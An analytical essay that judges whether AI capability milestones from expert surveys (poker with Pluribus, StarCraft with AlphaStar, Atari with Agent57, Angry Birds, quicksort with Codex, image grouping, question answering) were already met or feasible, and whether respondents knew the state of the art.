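Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, published in *Science* in July 2019, describes how Pluribus works and how it did against professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In this game, players make the best hand they can from two private cards and five shared ones, and may bet up to their whole stack.

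Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, starting with random moves. After each simulated hand, it reviewed one player's decisions and calculated how much more or less each alternative would have won. For each action, it kept a running total of these differences, which the researchers call regret, and in later hands it chose the actions with the highest totals more often. Because the game has too many situations to handle separately, the program grouped similar hands together and considered at most 14 bet sizes at a time.

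This produced a rough strategy for the whole game. During a match, Pluribus used it mainly in the first of the four betting rounds. After that, it searched a limited distance ahead for a better strategy. In this search, each player could continue with the rough strategy or with one of three versions of it, which leaned towards folding, calling or raising.

In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played five professionals at a time from a pool of 13, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. In a second experiment, the professionals Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played alone against five copies. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player in the world at this form of poker, did the same, but he finished after the researchers had submitted the final version of the paper, so it doesn't include him. gwern quotes his result in *Pluribus*, a Reddit thread that collects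 press reports and comments by the researchers.

The table gives Pluribus's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind, $100 in these games, is a compulsory bet that one player makes before seeing any cards.

| Opponents | Hands | Average won per hand | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Elias, against five copies | 5,000 | 40 | 22 |
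| Ferguson, against five copies | 5,000 | 25 | 20 |
| Loeliger, against five copies | 5,000 | 5 | 10 |

In the main experiment, Pluribus won almost $5 a hand, or about $1,000 an hour. Poker professionals consider that a decisive margin, according to Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker*. These figures include a correction for lucky cards, which reduced the variance of the results about ninefold.

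Even so, the margin in the main experiment is less than two standard errors. The researchers used a one-tailed test, which checks only whether Pluribus was winning, and got a p-value of 0.028. A two-tailed test would have given about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. But in the other experiment, Elias and Ferguson together lost 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. Combining the two experiments with equal weight gives a one-tailed p-value of about 0.002, so the wins as a whole are unlikely to be due to luck.

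The individual results are weaker. Alexander mentions that Pluribus beat a World Series champion. This was Ferguson, who won the Main Event, the best-known World Series tournament, in 2000, but his loss could be due to luck (p = 0.107). Loeliger lost by only half a standard error, so he may have been as good as the program or slightly better. But a player who can nearly tie with Loeliger is good enough to win the World Series, since many players below his level have won it.

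Elias thought an early version of Pluribus bluffed too often, though he could find no weaknesses in the final one. A commenter in the Reddit thread had spoken to another participant, who thought the program definitely had weaknesses. If it did, the professionals did not manage to exploit them, since Pluribus's results held fairly steady over the 12 days.

The more serious objection is that the experiments differed from tournament play. According to Brown and Sandholm's *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), the Main Event uses the same game, no-limit Texas hold'em. But in the experiments, every player began every hand with $10,000, or 100 big blinds, and the blinds never rose. The researchers did this so that they could treat each hand as a separate sample.

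In a tournament, players carry their chips from one hand to the next, and the blinds go up on a schedule. A player may have several hundred big blinds on the first day and only ten on the fourth, which calls for a very different strategy. Players who lose all their chips are out, so doubling a stack does not double its value in prize money, and a bet that gains chips on average can still be a mistake. Tournament tables also usually seat more than six players. Pluribus had shown none of these skills by 2022.

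The ESPAI's test is whether a rich lab could have added them in less than a year. Computing costs would not have been an obstacle. Pluribus's rough strategy took eight days to compute on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent, so a lab could have computed a hundred versions for different stack sizes for less than $15,000.

The method would also have carried over to playing for prize money. Self-play needs a score for each hand, and a lab could have replaced the chips won with an estimate of their worth in prize money. There is no proof that this kind of self-play finds a good strategy when prizes replace chips, but there was none for six-player poker either, and it worked there.

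Extra players would have made the problem harder, because the number of situations to search grows exponentially with each one. Testing would also have been slow. Noam Brown, who built Pluribus with Tuomas Sandholm, said the variance in poker made it very time-consuming to tell whether one version was better than another. Neither problem looks big enough to stop one of the best-resourced labs from succeeding within a year, especially since Brown also said in 2019 that building a superhuman poker program had become quite inexpensive.

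By the summer of 2022, labs had been able to study Pluribus's published method for three years. Pluribus had not literally done the task, but the task was almost certainly feasible. A respondent who knew about the tournament problem might have answered one year to be safe, but that problem does not support the median answer of five years.

### StarCraft

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, without seeing most of what the other is doing. The ESPAI milestone requires a system to "beat the best human Starcraft 2 players" at least half the time, and to do so "given a video of the screen".

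DeepMind's program AlphaStar came close to meeting the first condition. In 2019, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it had reached Grandmaster, the top league on the game's official server, with each of the three playable races. It ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players on the European server.

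Zhang and colleagues put AlphaStar in the top 0.15%, which matches its average rank in the original paper, and say this means roughly 1,000 players. But 0.15% of 90,000 players is about 135, so AlphaStar was closer to the top than they suggest.

AlphaStar was still not the best player. Vinyals and colleagues give ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 for its three races. To check their rating method, they also rated Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project, at about 6,335. Their formula for win probability implies that AlphaStar would beat him in about 46% of games with its strongest race and 19% with its weakest. Its chances against the world's top players would have been lower.

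An earlier version had won all ten of its games against Wünsch and another professional, Grzegorz Komincz, in December 2018. That version had advantages the team later removed. Its view of the map was limited only by the game's own rules, it could act more freely, and it played only one race on one map. Wünsch was also not playing his usual race. A prototype with a restricted view lost to Komincz.

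AlphaStar did not meet the second condition. Zhang and colleagues write that it used "video input", but the original paper describes a program that received a list of up to 512 units and other objects at each step, with the type, position and health of each. It also received a 128-by-128 grid map and figures such as its stock of resources. All this information came directly from the game's software, through what the researchers call the raw interface. That January, DeepMind (2019) had described the earlier version's input in much the same way.

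The mistake may come from AlphaStar's "camera". The program had to move a rectangular window around the map and received full details only for enemy units inside it. This imitated the limits of a human player's screen, but AlphaStar still received a list of units, not a picture. The list even included facts that people have to infer or remember, such as how soon an enemy unit could attack again. A program working from video would first have to recognise hundreds of small, overlapping figures.

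When DeepMind (2019) announced the result in October, it said that AlphaStar had played on the same maps and under the same conditions as human players. This was true of the matches, but the program received information about the game differently from human players.

It is unclear whether a lab could have met both conditions within a year. The forum reader who argued that StarCraft was feasible pointed to the limits on AlphaStar's speed, but the AlphaStar team's experiments, on a simplified version of the training, give this argument little support. Agents that could perform more actions per minute played worse, possibly because they spent their training on controlling individual units and learned fewer strategies.

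More training looks like a better route. AlphaStar rose from the top 0.5% of players after 27 days of training to the top 0.15% after 44 days, and each of its 12 agents used only 32 of Google's specialised chips for learning. A lab might have reached the very top by continuing, then added an image-recognition system to read the screen. But AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents could not study it. Brown and Sandholm note that people learned to beat programs at StarCraft and Dota 2, another strategy game, after more experience against them. So it is unclear whether the task was feasible in 2022, but no system had done it.

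### Atari

The ESPAI's Atari milestone is to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". The 2019 version also required the system to learn every game from scratch, without human demonstrations.

*Agent57* (DeepMind, March 2020) presented a program of the same name that beat the human benchmark score on all 57 Atari games in a standard test set. The program learned each game separately, using the screen images and the score. The set includes Frostbite, which both surveys single out because it requires planning towards intermediate goals.

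Zhang and colleagues count this as meeting the milestone, but Alexander and Levermore do not. Their tables give only the verdict, so readers have to infer the objection from the task description.

The most likely objection is to the word "all". Atari's best-known console had several hundred games, and Agent57 played 57 of them. Nobody knows whether it would have beaten professional testers at all the others.

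A second objection is that the human benchmark is low. It is a tester's score after a little practice, often far below what enthusiasts can achieve. This matters only under Alexander's label for the task, which is stricter than the survey's own description.

Agent57 also beat the benchmark only narrowly in some games. In Skiing, where scores are negative, it averaged about −4,203, compared with a human score of about −4,337. Scores varied by around 600 points between training runs, so some runs probably fell below the human score.

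The ESPAI itself provides the best argument on the other side. Another task on its list is to beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play. The background note says that an earlier DeepMind program outperformed professional testers "on 47% of games". DeepMind had tested that program on 49 games, so "games" in the note meant a standard test set. Many machine learning researchers would have read "all Atari games" the same way, because they used these test sets in their own work.

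The ESPAI's note on Frostbite also seems to reflect some progress. The 2019 survey said that such games "have posed problems" for deep Q-networks, an early type of game-playing program, while the 2023 ESPAI said that they "initially posed problems".

Agent57 reached the scores that made it famous after training on about 90 billion frames per game, which is 48 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. After a billion frames, or more than six months of play, it scored only 3,094 in Alien, about 1% of its eventual 252,890. The task sets no limit on practice, however, so the long training doesn't count against Agent57.

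The amount of practice needed would have mattered to a lab that wanted to try several hundred games, but it soon fell. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presents a successor to Agent57 that scored 41,049 in Alien after 200 million frames. Even after a billion frames, though, the successor scored only 51,870 in Beam Rider, where Agent57 had finished with 283,845.

A rich lab in 2022 could therefore have hired testers, trained a system on every Atari game and compared their scores. The system might well have beaten the testers on all of them, but earlier programs had needed special techniques for the hardest of the 57 games in the standard test set, and one or two games outside it could have needed more. Respondents who took "all" literally could reasonably answer a few years, while those who took it to mean the standard set should have answered zero.

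The 2019 respondents answered before Agent57 appeared, when nobody had yet met the milestone under either reading.

### Angry Birds

In Angry Birds, the player fires birds from a catapult to knock down structures and destroy the pigs inside them. The ESPAI milestone is to "play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players". The 2019 survey specified that this had to happen in the "Man vs Machine Challenge" of the annual Angry Birds AI Competition.

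Researchers repeatedly expected this milestone to come early. It has the earliest date in Zhang and colleagues' aggregate forecasts for both the 2016 and 2019 surveys, and the earliest median in 2022, although the 2016 medians put poker a year sooner. In 2016, the median respondent gave it a 90% chance of being achieved within six years. When Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts in 2023, he found no other that had missed so badly.

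The first Angry Birds competition, held in Sydney in 2012, had 16 contestants, and teams had five weeks to write a program. Humans beat the programs, according to a local newspaper, The Leader, in *In the wild world of Angry Birds man triumphs over machine*. Humans were still undefeated in Melbourne five years later, when a computer scientist from Dresden had the highest human score, according to TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*.

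The organisers were hopeful by July 2019. In *AI meets Angry Birds*, Renz, Ge and colleagues (2019) asked whether AI might overtake people that year, but it did not. In December 2022, *Angry AI Birds* (2022), a blog post about the competition, reported that the best programs played reasonably well but none came close to good human players. In November 2023, a month after the last ESPAI round covered here, AIhub's *Utilizing generative adversarial networks for stable structure generation in Angry Birds* (2023) reported that AI had still not reached human level.

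No machine victory since then appears to be on record, so as of December 2026 the milestone is best treated as unmet. But this is weak evidence of what current AI could do, because the reported failures involve programs from 2023 and earlier. General-purpose models have since become far better at reading images and carrying out long tasks, so a current system might win easily if somebody entered one.

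One explanation for the long delay is that the game is harder for a computer than it looks. *Angry Birds as a Challenge for Artificial Intelligence* explains that competing programs receive only screenshots and have no access to the game's internal physics. They have to identify the objects, judge how a structure will fall, and choose a shot, all on levels they have never seen. A small error in locating a block can change which parts of the structure collapse.

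Most programs look for a good shot with the current bird and do not plan for the next one. By the end of 2022, no program based on deep learning, the method behind AlphaStar and Agent57, had reached the competition's semi-finals. According to AIhub, one of the main obstacles is the small number and limited variety of levels available for training.

The other explanation is that nobody with enough money tried. Zhang and colleagues note that academic labs, which usually have less computing power than companies, had won the competition in most years. They also report that the organisers thought deep learning suited the task poorly because the programs received only video.

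Agent57 learned 57 games from images, so video alone can't be the obstacle. But Agent57 had decades of practice on each game, and Angry Birds entrants had neither the computing power for that much practice nor enough levels to practise on. A large company could have supplied both. It could have built its own copy of the game, generated millions of levels and trained on them, much as DeepMind ran thousands of StarCraft matches at once.

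Both explanations are probably partly right. Eleven years of failure by specialist teams shows that the game is hard for a small group, but not that it would have been hard for DeepMind, which never made a comparable public attempt. The failures are therefore weaker evidence against the ESPAI forecasts, which were about feasibility, than they seem. Angry Birds may have been feasible by 2020, as the 2016 respondents expected, without anyone making the effort to prove it. This argument doesn't apply to the 2019 respondents, who were forecasting a public win. Their aggregate date of late 2022 passed without one.

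### Go and other tasks that limit practice

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016, two months before the first ESPAI opened. A reader who sees only the short label "beat humans at Go" might conclude that the respondents overlooked AlphaGo's win.

The full description rules AlphaGo out. The system must beat the best players while "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". By the background note's estimate, Lee had played 50,000 games in his life and AlphaGo had played 100 million against itself, 2,000 times as many. Here the task was deliberately worded to exclude a well-known success, and none of the graders counts the task as met.

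Two other game tasks have similar limits. One is to beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play. At 60 frames a second, that is 72,000 frames, less than a millionth of what Agent57 used. The other is to play a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a novice after less than ten minutes. Agent57's success is almost no evidence that AI could do either, so respondents who gave later dates for these tasks were not overlooking it.

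### Verdicts at each survey date

The table applies each survey's own test, so the 2019 column counts only public results. "Arguably met" means a careful reader of the description could decide either way. For StarCraft and Angry Birds, "not met" means no system had shown the ability, since nobody can know what a well-funded lab could have built.

Poker is the only one of these games where researchers clearly forecast a future date for a task that was already feasible. Atari may be another, but only for respondents who had the standard test set in mind.

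| Task | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | Words that decide the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | not met | arguably met, so not asked | clearly met | clearly met | "well enough to win the World Series" |
| StarCraft | not met | not met, not asked | not met | not met | "the best human" players; "a video of the screen" |
| Atari | not met | not met | arguably met | arguably met | "all Atari games" |
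| Angry Birds | not met | not met | not met | not met | "new levels"; "the best human players" |
| Go with human amounts of practice | not met | not met, not asked | not met | not met | "only on as many games" |

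## Disputed tasks in code, images and language

People who disagree about poker or StarCraft mostly argue about the conditions of play, because a game has a winner. Code, pictures and essays have no such clear result, so a grader deciding whether a program had done one of these tasks by 2022 has to settle how good the work must be and what the program may have seen beforehand. These judgments matter because eight of Alexander's nine early milestones, all except poker, are tasks of this kind.

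### Writing quicksort in Python

Quicksort is a standard way to sort a list. It picks one item, moves smaller items to one side and larger ones to the other, then does the same to each side. The ESPAI milestone is to write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code" for simple algorithms like this one. The full description, in an appendix to Grace and colleagues' paper, adds that the system is "given only" two things to work from, a definition of a sorted list and a few worked examples in which quicksort puts a list in order.

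The system behind the 2021 date is almost certainly Codex, which OpenAI announced that July. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe how they took GPT language models with up to 12 billion parameters and trained them further on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

HumanEval, the set of problems used to test Codex, contains 164 programming problems written by hand, because GitHub already contains answers to many published exercises. Each problem consists of a function's name and a short description of what it should do. An answer counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's automatic tests, an average of 7.7 per problem.

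The researchers had the model write n = 200 programs for each problem and counted the number c that passed. They then estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts would succeed:

pass@k = average over all problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the 200 are all wrong. If 10 of the 200 are right, a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time, but a hundred attempts almost always include a success (99.9%).

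The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each and about 70% with a hundred. GPT-3, an earlier general language model, solved none. A version of Codex with extra training on correct, self-contained functions solved 37.7% with one attempt and 77.5% with a hundred. Chen and colleagues still expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory course to solve more of the problems than Codex. They also found that each extra step in a chain of instructions cut its success rate by a factor of two to three.

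HumanEval covers a wide range of problems, so its scores are weak evidence about quicksort. Moradi Dakhel, Majdinasab and colleagues (2022) tested quicksort directly in *GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer*. Copilot is a commercial tool that runs on a version of Codex and suggests code as a programmer types. The researchers asked it for eight sorting algorithms, describing each in their own words so that Copilot would be less likely to reproduce a memorised answer. They made three requests for each algorithm, collected up to ten suggestions per request, and repeated the exercise 30 days later. To pass, a suggestion had to sort correctly and use the algorithm described.

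| Algorithm | Correct suggestions, first trial | Correct suggestions, second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 100% | 100% |
| Quicksort | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Selection sort | 14.3% | 13.3% |
| Bubble sort | 100% | 0% |
| Bucket sort | 85.7% | 0% |
| Merge sort | 33.3% | 0% |
| Radix sort | 10% | 0% |
| Heap sort | 0% | 9.1% |

Moradi Dakhel and colleagues report averages of 51% and 35% for the two trials, but these leave out the algorithms that Copilot never got right. Counting those as zero gives 45% and 17%.

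Five out of six quicksort suggestions were therefore wrong. One split the list into items at even and odd positions, sorted each half with Python's built-in command, and joined the halves, which doesn't produce a sorted list. But in both trials at least one suggestion was a correct, efficient quicksort. If each suggestion had an independent one-in-six chance of being right, a batch of ten would contain at least one correct suggestion 84% of the time.

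A low success rate per attempt also matters less for this milestone than it seems to, because the specification of what counts as sorted can be used to test each program. A lab could have had the model write a hundred programs, run each on a few lists, and kept one that worked. The scoring was also stricter than the milestone. The survey asks for "code that sorts a list", so an efficient program that used a method other than quicksort might well have met it.

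Stein-Perlman's remaining objection, based on the words "given only", was that the models had already seen quicksort in training. Levermore replied that those words describe what the system receives in the request, and that a limit on training would read "trained only on". He pointed to the StarCraft milestone, where a system is "given a video of the screen" while it plays but may presumably learn from other things first.

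The rest of the survey supports him, because other milestones state their training conditions explicitly. The Go milestone limits the games a system may train on, the list-sorting milestone mentions "any training set used", and the image milestone describes the labelled pictures that a system trains on. The Python description doesn't mention training.

On the other side, the two permitted items look carefully chosen, since they contain enough for a clever reader to work out quicksort but no code. That makes sense as a test of whether a machine can invent the program, which is what program synthesis researchers were mostly trying to achieve in 2016. A model that has read quicksort code hundreds of times can reproduce it without inventing anything.

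Neither experiment used the input the milestone prescribes. HumanEval describes each function, and Moradi Dakhel and colleagues described each algorithm in words, which helps more than examples of half-sorted lists. A lab could have run the strict version within a year by deleting every sorting program from the training data, retraining, and supplying only the specification and the examples. There is no record that anyone did, and Codex's trouble with long chains of steps is a reason to doubt it would have passed.

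Levermore's reading fits the text better, so the task was probably feasible by 2021. But a respondent could reasonably have read it the other way and answered three years.

### Sorting lists longer than any in training

A different milestone requires the system itself to learn to efficiently sort lists of numbers much longer than any it trained on, "without being given the form of the solution". The survey's example of this kind of learning is the Neural GPU, a network that Kaiser and Sutskever trained in 2015 to add binary numbers of up to 20 digits. It then added far longer ones without error. Another type of network had already learned to sort from stack traces, which are step-by-step records of a sorting program at work, but under the survey's background note that counts as too much help.

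Alexander and Levermore both count this milestone as met, but by different systems. Alexander credits ChatGPT with five milestones. He doesn't name them, but he gives the waits that respondents had forecast: five, four, five, ten and nine years. The only set of tasks in his table that fits these numbers is list sorting, the three question-answering tasks and explaining game moves.

Levermore relied on *The Case for a Learned Sorting Algorithm*, which Kristo, Vaidya and colleagues published in 2020. Their program uses a small sample of a list to estimate how the numbers are distributed, then uses that estimate to put each number close to its final position. A conventional method then sorts any numbers still out of order. On lists of up to a billion numbers, the program ran on average 3.38 times as fast as the standard sorting routine in the programming language C++.

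This program meets the condition about length, since it learns from a sample much smaller than the list. But its designers chose the method, which was to predict positions, fill buckets and correct the remaining errors, and the program learned only the distribution of the numbers. If the program did count, the date would be 2020, and list sorting would join poker among the tasks achieved before the 2022 survey. Neither grader's case supports the 2022 date unless ChatGPT could do the task.

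The evidence suggests that ChatGPT could not reliably sort long lists. In *Graph of Thoughts* (2023), Besta, Blach and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, the model family that ChatGPT launched with, to sort lists of 32, 64 and 128 single digits. It could not sort the longer lists consistently, because its output had the wrong number of repeated digits. At launch, ChatGPT could also handle only a few thousand words at a time, too few for very long lists.

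ChatGPT could write a program that sorts a list of any length. But the survey treats writing a sorting program and learning to sort as separate tasks, and states the difference in its description of the Python task. A model that learned the program from GitHub has also seen the form of the solution.

So this milestone probably doesn't belong on the list of those achieved by October 2023. One of the best-funded labs might have managed it in a year, since it is a small research problem and Neural GPUs had solved similar ones, but it had little commercial value. Respondents who put it some years away contradicted no published result.

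### Grouping pictures of unseen classes

In the image task, a system trains on labelled pictures of some classes of object, such as dogs and cats. It then has to sort unlabelled pictures of classes it wasn't trained on, perhaps birds and rabbits, into piles that each contain one class. The classes should resemble those of ImageNet, and the system doesn't need to name them.

Researchers call this novel class discovery. It is difficult because the features a network learns for telling dogs from cats may be useless for other classes, as Han (2021) explains in describing a system called AutoNovel. Even if the features are useful, the network still has to work out which of the new pictures belong together.

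Alexander doesn't name the 2021 result he had in mind. Besides AutoNovel, a good candidate is UNO, the system described in *A Unified Objective for Novel Class Discovery* (Fini, Sangineto and colleagues, August 2021).

UNO makes two altered copies of each picture by cropping it at random and shifting its colours. For a labelled picture, the network learns to predict the label. For an unlabelled one, it predicts a group for each copy and learns to match the prediction for the other copy. The network could do this by putting every unlabelled picture in the same group, so Fini and colleagues required the predictions in each batch to spread evenly over the groups.

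UNO beat the previous best method by 8 percentage points on ImageNet and by about 10 on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures. On ImageNet, it grouped about 90% of the pictures correctly when it had to separate 30 new classes.

It is unclear whether this counts as "correctly", because the survey doesn't set a standard. Most of its other tasks include a comparison, such as a typical human or the best players, but this one has none. A respondent who required near-perfect grouping could say in 2022 that the task remained unfinished, while one with a looser standard could say it had been done several years earlier. Fini and colleagues trace research on the problem to methods about three years older than theirs.

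One could also object that Fini and colleagues told UNO in advance how many new classes there were. In January 2022, Vaze, Han and colleagues criticised existing methods in *Generalized Category Discovery* for relying on this number, and for assuming that the unlabelled pictures came entirely from new classes or entirely from known ones. That assumption is harmless here, because the milestone is only about unseen classes. Knowing the number is a real advantage, since a person with a pile of unfamiliar pictures would have to decide how many kinds there were. But the milestone's description doesn't forbid it, and an earlier method had already tackled estimating the number from the pictures themselves.

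UNO trained on the pictures it had to group. A stricter reader might also object to this, but the training used no labels for those pictures, and any system has to process pictures to group them.

Research on category discovery continues. *Category Discovery* (2025), a survey of the field, compares the task to botanists using labelled specimens to sort new samples into known species and to notice new ones. *Label Agnostic Category Discovery* (Bian, 2026) tries to avoid any assumption about how the new classes relate to the old. These problems are harder than the milestone, so continuing research on them is not evidence that the milestone was out of reach.

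As worded, the task was probably achieved in 2021. The case is weaker than the one for poker because it depends on accepting about 90% accuracy, and far fewer people will have heard of UNO than of Pluribus.

### Answering questions

The survey includes three question-answering tasks, and the short labels hide large differences between them.

- The factoid task is to answer any "easily Googleable" factoid question better than an expert with internet access, "having found the answers on the internet". One example is the name of the poisonous substance in oleander plants.
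- The open-ended task has the same conditions, but the questions need some explanation, such as what it means if the lights dim when a microwave starts.
- The third task is to give good answers to factual questions with no definite correct answer. The examples include whether the thylacine, an Australian marsupial, is extinct, and how safe it is to see a chiropractor.

Alexander credits all three to ChatGPT. But ChatGPT could not search the web when OpenAI launched it on 30 November 2022. It answered from what it had learned in training, so it did not find its answers on the internet in the sense the survey intended. Alexander omits the internet condition from his labels for the first two tasks. OpenAI also warned at launch that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but incorrect answers, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to beat experts on *any* simple question.

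Less famous systems had been searching the web for some time. In December 2021, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI published *WebGPT*, which describes a version of GPT-3 that could search Bing, open pages, copy passages and write an answer with references. They first trained it to imitate people doing the same research, then used human ratings of its answers to improve them. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that a second model, trained on those ratings, scored highest.

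WebGPT answered questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, similar to the survey's open-ended examples. Judges preferred its answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. The people using the browser were contractors, not experts on each topic. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, compared with 94% for humans.

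Six months before the 2022 survey, a published system was slightly better than ordinary people at researching open-ended questions online. This did not demonstrate the milestone, but it is good evidence that the milestone was feasible. A lab starting in the summer of 2022 had a year to improve from the level of a careful contractor to that of an expert, and could build on a much stronger model than GPT-3. OpenAI has said that it finished training GPT-4 that August. By February 2023, Microsoft had combined GPT-4 with web search in the Bing chatbot.

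The factoid task is harder to judge because the questions are so easy. An expert with a search engine will correctly name the poison in oleander nearly every time. A machine can match that accuracy and will be faster, but it can hardly be more accurate. If matching the expert's accuracy at higher speed counts as better, the task was probably feasible by 2022. If a system has to be right more often than the expert, the task may be close to impossible on questions like these, and a forecast of a few years would be too optimistic.

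The third task requires only good answers, and the system doesn't have to beat an expert or search the web. ChatGPT launched less than four months after the survey closed and gave sensible answers to questions of this kind from the start, so the ability was already feasible in the summer of 2022. The median forecast of ten years was therefore considerably worse than those for poker or Python. It was also a different kind of mistake, because respondents could not yet have tried ChatGPT.

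### Speech, video, essays and game moves

The milestone is to transcribe speech in varied accents and a noisy environment "as well as a typical human can". OpenAI released Whisper, its speech recognition system, on 21 September 2022, seven weeks after the survey closed. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), Radford, Kim and colleagues report that they trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio and compared it with professional transcription services on 25 recordings. The best service, which combined people with software, had an error rate about one percentage point lower than Whisper's. The services that used only people beat Whisper by a smaller margin.

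A typical human transcribes worse than a professional, so Whisper probably meets the milestone on ordinary recordings. Whether it does on noisy ones is less certain. Whisper held up better than other programs when the researchers added the sounds of a busy pub, but they didn't compare it with people under those conditions. One of Levermore's readers judged it probably better than a typical person on standard accents without noise. On a sample chosen for noise and varied accents, it seemed slightly worse than a typical person. If Whisper meets the milestone, the milestone was feasible during the 2022 survey, because OpenAI must already have been building Whisper then.

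The 3D task is to watch a short video of a scene and produce a realistic video of it from a substantially different angle. *NeRF* (Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) had shown how to train a small network on photographs of one scene to render it from new positions. But the survey's example is a walk through a house along a very different path, which would pass surfaces that the first camera never filmed. NeRF can't fill those in, so whether it had achieved the task depends on how different the path has to be.

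The history essays reported from ChatGPT's first months got poor marks. Besides the essay on whaling that earned 5 out of 9, Levermore cites, in the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a high-school teacher who gave two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or less. GPT-4 did much better. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the top mark of 5 for GPT-4 and a 4 for GPT-3.5 on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which American high-school students take for university credit. The exam includes two essays, but multiple-choice and short-answer questions make up more than half of the mark.

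The essay must also "pass plagiarism detectors". In 2016 that meant software that compares an essay with existing texts, and a language model that writes new sentences will usually pass. In April 2023 Turnitin, which makes one of the most widely used plagiarism checkers, added a separate tool for spotting AI writing. Requiring an essay to pass this tool too, as a strict reader might, seems to stretch the word "plagiarism", and such tools are unreliable.

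The last task is to explain a machine's moves in any computer game the machine plays well, in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman". On a literal reading, the explanation only has to feel complete, so a chatbot that watches a chess program and makes up a convincing reason for each move would pass, even if the program chose the move for some other reason. This makes the milestone easier than it first appears, and may be why graders accepted ChatGPT's explanations of its own moves in Scrabble and chess. In the chess game, ChatGPT explained its moves well until it started making impossible ones.

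But building a machine that plays chess badly doesn't show that anyone can explain the moves of one that plays well. To explain AlphaStar's moves, a system would have to follow a StarCraft match, which ChatGPT could not do in 2022. OpenAI began letting users show GPT-4 pictures in September 2023, so by the 2023 survey a lab could at least have tried to build a system that explained a machine's moves in many games.

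### Verdicts at the 2022 and 2023 surveys

The table separates what a respondent could have read about before the 2022 survey from what was feasible. "Arguably" again marks tasks that careful readers could disagree about.

As of 2026, the coding and question-answering tasks are routine for general-purpose AI models, which can search the web and write programs far longer than quicksort.

| Task | Published before the 2022 survey | Feasible in summer 2022 | Feasible in October 2023 | What decides the verdict |
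|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code for quicksort | probably | probably | probably | whether "given only" limits training |
| Sorting long lists | no | unclear | unclear | "without being given the form of the solution" |
| Grouping images | probably | probably | probably | how accurate "correctly" has to be |
| Factoid questions | no | arguably | arguably | whether a tie with an expert is enough |
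| Open-ended questions | arguably | probably | probably | "better than an expert" |
| Questions with no definite answer | arguably | yes | yes | only "good answers" required |
| Transcribing speech | no | probably | probably | how noisy the recording is |
| 3D scene from video | arguably | arguably | arguably | how different the new angle is |
| History essay | no | probably | yes | "high grades" |
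| Explaining game moves | no | unclear | arguably | "any computer game" |

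## The view that respondents did not know the state of the art

Doubts about the wording can explain many of the late answers on Python and image grouping, but not the median forecast for poker. A simpler explanation for all three would be that most respondents had not heard that a program could do these tasks. They would then have been giving good-faith forecasts for milestones reached one to three years earlier.

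### The steps of the argument

Set out in full, the argument is:

1. By the summer of 2022, AI had done the task, or a rich lab could have built a system to do it within a year.
2. The result was public.
3. Respondents understood the question and answered it sincerely.
4. Anyone who understood the question and knew of the result would have answered zero, or close to it.
5. More than half of the respondents gave a date well in the future, so more than half did not know.

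The evidence that the task was feasible and the result public is strong for poker and reasonably good for Python and image grouping. The argument cannot apply to most of the tasks that Alexander credits to ChatGPT, because OpenAI released ChatGPT after the 2022 survey had closed.

The surveys provide almost no evidence of what respondents knew. No question covered whether AI had already done a task or which system was best at it. A researcher who wrote "five years" beside the poker task might never have heard of Pluribus, might have read about it in 2019 but not thought of it during a quick survey, or might have known it well but doubted that it could win a tournament.

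Some respondents seem to have answered carelessly. In 2023, 196 of the 2,778 respondents gave probabilities that fell over time, which can't be right if a task stays feasible once it becomes feasible. Others entered a calendar year when the form asked for a number of years. Grace and colleagues removed or corrected these answers, but respondents who answered consistently could still have misunderstood what "feasible" meant.

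### Why an AI researcher might not know

Expert surveys rest on the assumption that experts know their field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists respondents' "direct knowledge of technical progress and challenges" as a strength of such surveys. Grace and colleagues say that researchers' familiarity with AI puts them in a good position to make educated guesses, though the respondents are not experts in forecasting. Respondents don't need forecasting skill to date a milestone that has already been achieved, only the kind of knowledge that experts should have.

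Most AI researchers work on a small part of the field. Alexander points out that many of the respondents had invented a computer vision program or helped robot arms assemble cars. He is explaining why they might have no considered view about human-level AI, but they also had no professional reason to follow poker programs.

The random assignment of tasks made this worse. Suppose that three of the 39 tasks in 2023 were in a researcher's own subject. The chance that none of them was among the four that the researcher dated is

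(36 × 35 × 34 × 33) / (39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.72,

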